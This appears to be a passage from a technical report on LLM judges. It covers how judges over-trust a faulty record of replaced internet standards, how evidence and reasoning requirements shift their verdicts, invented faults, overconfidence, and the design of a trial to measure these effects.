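A second judge may also receive the results of an earlier check and trust them too much. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards, which newer documents often replace. Each judge saw a question, an answer that cited an outdated standard, and the titles, dates and abstracts of that standard and its replacement. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that said one standard replaced the other, so the judge had to infer this.

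In some conditions the judge also received a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. When the record was correct, the judges caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
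|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record at all, and the judges passed almost all the missed answers without comment. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, didn't restore the lost catches. When the judges were given a way to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 items, but the other three judges each used it on at most three.

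The judges had reason to trust the record. The texts never stated that the old standard had been replaced, and similar titles and abstracts are weaker evidence than an official list. The record also prevented errors. GPT-5.5 wrongly treated 8 of 48 valid standards as replaced when it had only the texts, and none when it also had the record. The warning restored the correct detections that had been lost, but it also brought back all eight false alarms. The test covers 48 replacements in one collection of documents, too few to rank the judges.

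A report from a quotation checker could have the same effect on a second judge. "All quotations verified" would be true of C, just as "no replacement recorded" was true of the standards. The second judge might take this to mean that the verdict is sound. A developer could have the second judge assess the rationale before it receives the report, or state in the report that the checker has verified only that the quoted words exist.

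## How an evidence requirement can distort the verdict

An evidence requirement can also change the verdict, even when every quotation is genuine and relevant. The judge may overlook faults that it can't quote, find faults that aren't there, or become too confident. Extra instructions can shift a verdict for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In most of the experiments on these effects, judges had to give brief reasons rather than quotations, which is a milder requirement than the one in the drug-trial prompt.

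### Faults that are hard to quote

Suppose a judge compares two new summaries of the drug trial. The first is complete but gives the number of patients as 241 instead of 240. The second has no errors but leaves out the result on hospital admissions. Most doctors would probably find the first more useful. But a judge that has to quote a fault can quote "241" from the first summary and can't quote an omission from the second, so it may prefer the second. It could also neglect tone and coherence, since no single sentence proves that a text is condescending or badly organised.

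There is little evidence for this crowding out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code and attaches each comment to a quotation from the code. They warn that real bugs can extend over many lines and be hard to locate, but they didn't investigate such bugs, which a quotation requirement seems most likely to hide.

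A newer experiment found no sign of crowding out, but it is a weak test. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person had picked the better response or called a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. When the judges assessed one criterion per call, asking them for reasons barely changed their agreement with people on naturalness (+0.1 points) and overall quality (+0.3), but lowered it by 4.6 points on truthfulness, where specific faults should be easiest to quote. The opposite pattern would be more likely if giving reasons drew attention away from general qualities. But the judges didn't have to quote anything, and with only one criterion per call, they had no other criteria to distract them.

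A developer can reduce the risk by accepting other kinds of evidence, such as a source sentence for an omission or, as in RULERS, a short diagnosis for coherence. Scoring tone and coherence in a separate call also helps, so that a quotable slip like "241" doesn't decide those scores.

### Invented and magnified faults

A judge told to list specific faults may list some even when the text is sound. It may also treat a trivial fault as serious because it has found nothing else.

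McAleese and colleagues observed this trade-off in code review. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. Human contractors reported far fewer invented or trivial problems but also missed more of the bugs planted for the study.

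A simple calculation shows why the two rise together. Suppose each claim has a 30% chance of naming the one real fault and a 20% chance of being false, and that claims are independent. A judge that makes k claims then has these chances of catching the fault and of making at least one false claim:

catch = 1 − 0.7^k, false claim = 1 − 0.8^k

The chances are 30% and 20% with one claim, and 76% and 59% with four. If the text is sound, the extra claims can only do harm. Under the drug-trial prompt, a single invented contradiction would lower a perfect summary's score from 5 to 2.

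McAleese and colleagues controlled the trade-off with a search. A program repeatedly made the model begin a new quotation from the code and comment on it, which produced 28 candidate critiques. It then chose the one with the highest value of

r + λh

where r is a reward model's score for the critique, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ sets how much an extra passage is worth. Suppose one critique has two passages and a score of 1.0, and another has five passages and a score of 0.4. The program picks the longer one only if λ is above 0.2. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training other models.

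Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. The resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and included fewer invented bugs.

These models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and newer judges may invent less. But in the 2026 experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a judge still reported errors in error-free answers, even when it had the correct source. Judges in PRIMEAPE also exaggerated differences between responses. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges all gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave a different one. In 57% of those cases, the judges preferred one response where the annotator saw a tie. The judges gave no reasons there, so a demand for reasons didn't cause the error, although it could make it worse. When judges had to explain their verdicts, agreement fell most on truthfulness, where people had called a tie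 on 72% of comparisons. But agreement on safety fell by only 1.7 points, even though 95% of those comparisons were ties, so ties can't be the whole explanation.

The developer should state in the prompt that the text may have no faults and that the judge can answer "none found". The prompt should not ask for a fixed number of faults. A separate check can then test whether each reported fault is real and whether it matters under the rubric. The developer should also test the judge on sound texts, because a judge that reports faults in every text can score well on a test set of only faulty texts.

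### Overconfidence after written reasoning

Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score on the scale. Most developers keep only the most likely score, which can hide a slight preference that the probabilities show. Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The responses tie on the most likely score, 7, but A is ahead on the mean, 7.4 to 6.6.

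Written reasoning can remove the information carried by the spread of a judge's scores. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges score responses from 1 to 9, either directly or after writing a brief explanation. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, the explanation reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from about 0.8 points to 0.3. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.5.

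The next table shows how often the judges preferred the right response on RewardBench, with ties counting as half. All figures use the mean of the probabilities. In the last two columns, the judge saw both responses and picked one.

| Judge | Separate scores, with reasoning | Without | Picking one, with reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
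| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Reasoning made all four judges less accurate when they scored each response separately, though the difference for GPT-4o was tiny. When developers keep only the most likely score, removing the reasoning helps by 1.4 points on average instead of 6.5. Most of the damage is therefore to information beyond the most likely score, which many developers already discard. The three small judges did better with reasoning when they had to pick one of two responses, perhaps because comparing two texts directly is harder for them.

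A narrower spread is a problem only if the judge hasn't become correspondingly more accurate. When GPT-4o picked a response after reasoning, it put almost all its probability on one choice (an average standard deviation of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1), but its accuracy was about 88%, so its confidence was much too high. In *Cherry-pick Override*, the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b were similarly close to certain after it reasoned.

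This happens because the judge commits to one line of reasoning. If x is the item, v the verdict and z a possible chain of reasons, the judge's overall probability for a verdict is

p(v | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(v | x, z)

After the judge has written one chain, the developer sees only p(v | x, z) for that chain. This probability can be close to 1 even if half of the other chains would have led to the opposite verdict.

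Wang and colleagues recommend using the mean of the probabilities, usually without reasoning. If a developer needs the rationale, or the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, they can run the judge several times and average the verdicts. This approximates the sum in the formula, but it costs more and the paper didn't test it. The study also used only one reasoning prompt for each way of judging, and its judges are old models.

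Reading the rationale is a poor way to detect overconfidence, because the rationale for a wrong verdict is usually a coherent argument for it. Mikhailov and colleagues had annotators read judges' rationales without the responses and say which response each rationale favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the annotators inferred that verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%.

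### Agreement with people, with and without reasons

PRIMEAPE also tests whether asking for reasons makes verdicts better or worse overall. The judge assessed the five criteria either all in a single call or each in a separate call. Each setup was run with and without a request for one or two sentences of reasoning per criterion before the verdict.

The table gives agreement with people as macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "A", "B" and "tie" so that a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Each figure is an average over the twelve judges.

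| Language | One call, no reasons | One call, reasons | Separate calls, no reasons | Separate calls, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.2 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| French | 35.6 | 33.9 | 33.4 | 29.7 |
| Hindi | 52.0 | 53.6 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Norwegian | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 34.5 |
| Spanish | 37.4 | 42.3 | 38.8 | 37.9 |
| Urdu | 44.3 | 44.6 | 42.2 | 39.7 |
| Yoruba | 31.4 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
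| Average | 38.3 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 36.6 |

Asking for reasons raised average agreement slightly when the judge assessed everything in one call and lowered it slightly when the judge used separate calls. The gain in single calls comes mostly from weak judges whose verdicts a program often couldn't read. An unreadable verdict counts as an error, and asking for reasons happened to make more of these judges' verdicts readable, raising the share from 63% to 78% for Phi-4-mini and from 73% to 90% for Qwen2.5 7B. These two and Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.0 points of agreement on average, while six of the other nine judges lost agreement. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of readable verdicts fell from 98% to 84%.

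Seven judges, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave readable verdicts at least 90% of the time in all four conditions. Requiring reasons did not change these judges' average agreement in single calls, but lowered it by 2.0 points in separate calls, where their ordinary accuracy also fell by 4.0 points. These drops are better evidence that requiring reasons harms the verdicts, because unreadable verdicts explain little of them.

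The differences between languages are less informative. Reasons in single calls raised agreement most in Spanish, but Spanish has only 86 comparisons, while English has 1,242. In separate calls, agreement fell in every language, but the 95% intervals for the change include zero in Hindi, Spanish and Yoruba.

It isn't clear why separate calls did worse. The judges wrote about twice as much per criterion in them, 65 words and symbols on average compared with 33. Perhaps a judge that has to discuss truthfulness alone will turn a small difference into a reason, whereas in a single call it can mention the difference under another criterion. The extra text didn't affect all rationales alike. Mikhailov and colleagues used an entailment model to infer a preference from each rationale. With separate calls, its agreement with the human preference rose from 52% to 57% for GPT-5 and fell from 52% to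 42% for Llama 3.1 70B. (The entailment model matched human readers on only 72% of a sample, so these figures are approximate.)

The study can't show what reasoning does in general. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason privately before they answer, so they may still have reasoned in the condition without written reasons. Only one person labelled each comparison, and each judge gave only one answer per condition.

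### Formats, wording and checklists

Asking for reasons has a small effect compared with changing a prompt's wording. In PRIMEAPE, Phi-4-mini scored 38.4 on the English items with one prompt and 17.5 with another that asked about the same five criteria. The share of readable verdicts fell from 99% to 52%, which must account for much of the drop. Stronger judges were steadier, and the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 varied by less than one point across three prompts. But the ranking of judges depended on the wording, and the same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion.

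The comparison of reasons used only one prompt per language, so another wording might have removed or increased the 1.5-point loss. A developer who adds an evidence requirement should test several prompt wordings with and without the requirement, and report unreadable verdicts separately from wrong ones.

Splitting a judgement into criteria can also change its result. In PRIMEAPE, when judges gave no reasons, assessing the criteria together or separately made almost no difference. When they gave reasons, separate calls lowered agreement for every judge, by 3.0 points on average. In RuVerBench, by contrast, putting several criteria into one call hurt every judge, but those judges were assessing long coding logs. PRIMEAPE's responses were short, typically a few hundred words, so a judge could easily keep track of all five criteria.

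Checklists had similarly mixed results in experiments by Hong and colleagues. A checklist can also distort the verdict by weighting minor and serious items equally, unless the judge still gives its own overall verdict.

### When reasoning makes answers worse

Psychologists have found that giving reasons can make people's preferences worse. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with experts than students who simply rated them. One explanation is that people base their ratings on reasons that are easy to put into words, even if those reasons had little to do with their original liking. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), by Ryan Liu and colleagues, found that step-by-step reasoning also made language models worse at some tasks where deliberation harms people. Asking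 LLM judges for reasons may have a similar effect, but the comparison is limited because checking a summary against its source relies on evidence that can be put into words, whereas rating jam relies on taste.

Research on newer models also finds that the effect depends on the task. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended thinking helps with questions about social intent but hurts on some trick questions and questions about simple physics, where further reasoning can replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied questions about what other people believe or intend, and found that models failed more often when they reasoned longer. That could be partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but limiting its length also helped.

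The same paper found that models often worked backwards from the answer options to justify one of them. Making the model reason first and match its conclusion to the options afterwards reduced this. A judge could similarly list what a good summary of the source must contain before it sees the summaries. Neither paper tested judges, so this approach would still need to be tested.

By contrast, *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of LLM judges, reports that longer reasoning has significantly improved the accuracy and fairness of judges. Reasoning should help most when the verdict depends on several steps, such as comparing each claim in a summary with a long source, and least when the judge can already tell which response is better and gives reasons only because they are required.

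A quotation is also useful whether or not it improves accuracy, because a person or program can check it. A developer who only wants to rank models could drop the evidence requirement and average the judge's probabilities instead, since the evidence step added little to RULERS' agreement with people. If someone will use the assessment to fix a text, knowing what to fix may be worth losing one or two points.

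Asking for the verdict first and the evidence in a later call protects the verdict from the evidence requirement, but the judge may then just pick evidence that supports it. The later call is more useful if the judge in that call isn't shown the verdict. The developer can then send the item to a person when the evidence and the verdict disagree.

### A trial that would measure both gains and losses

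To measure these effects together, a researcher could give the same judge the same items with and without an evidence requirement. A third condition that asks for reasons but not quotations would help separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of quoting. The researcher would keep the rubric, source and output format the same, try several wordings of each prompt, and run each one several times, since verdicts can change by chance.

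The items would be summaries of four kinds: sound ones, ones with a planted false claim, ones with a planted omission, and ones with true sentences in a confusing order. The researcher would record whether each verdict was right, how many faults the judge invented, and how many omissions it missed. Without the evidence requirement, the judge may not give a rationale in which to count invented faults. But both errors can be measured from the verdicts in every condition, because a sound summary loses marks when the judge invents a fault, and a summary with an omission gets full marks when the judge misses it. The rationales would then show whether a correct low score was for the planted fault or an invented one.

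These invented results show why overall accuracy isn't enough:

| Kind of summary (100 of each) | Correct without the requirement | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 85 | 72 |
| False claim | 60 | 88 |
| Omission | 55 | 45 |
| Confusing order | 60 | 55 |
| Total | 260 of 400 | 260 of 400 |

The judge's accuracy is 65% with or without the evidence requirement, but the requirement makes it much better at catching false claims and worse at everything else. In practice, the effect on accuracy would depend on the mix of texts. If 70% of real summaries were sound and each type of fault affected 10%, the requirement would lower accuracy from 77% to 69%. If most summaries contained a false claim, the requirement would raise accuracy.

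The trial would need to be fairly large. If the requirement changes whether the verdict is right on a share q of n items, the 95% interval for a small change in accuracy is roughly

± 1.96 × √(q / n)

With q at 20%, 500 omissions would give an interval of about ±4 points. Detecting a change as small as 1.5 points would take about 3,400 items of each kind.
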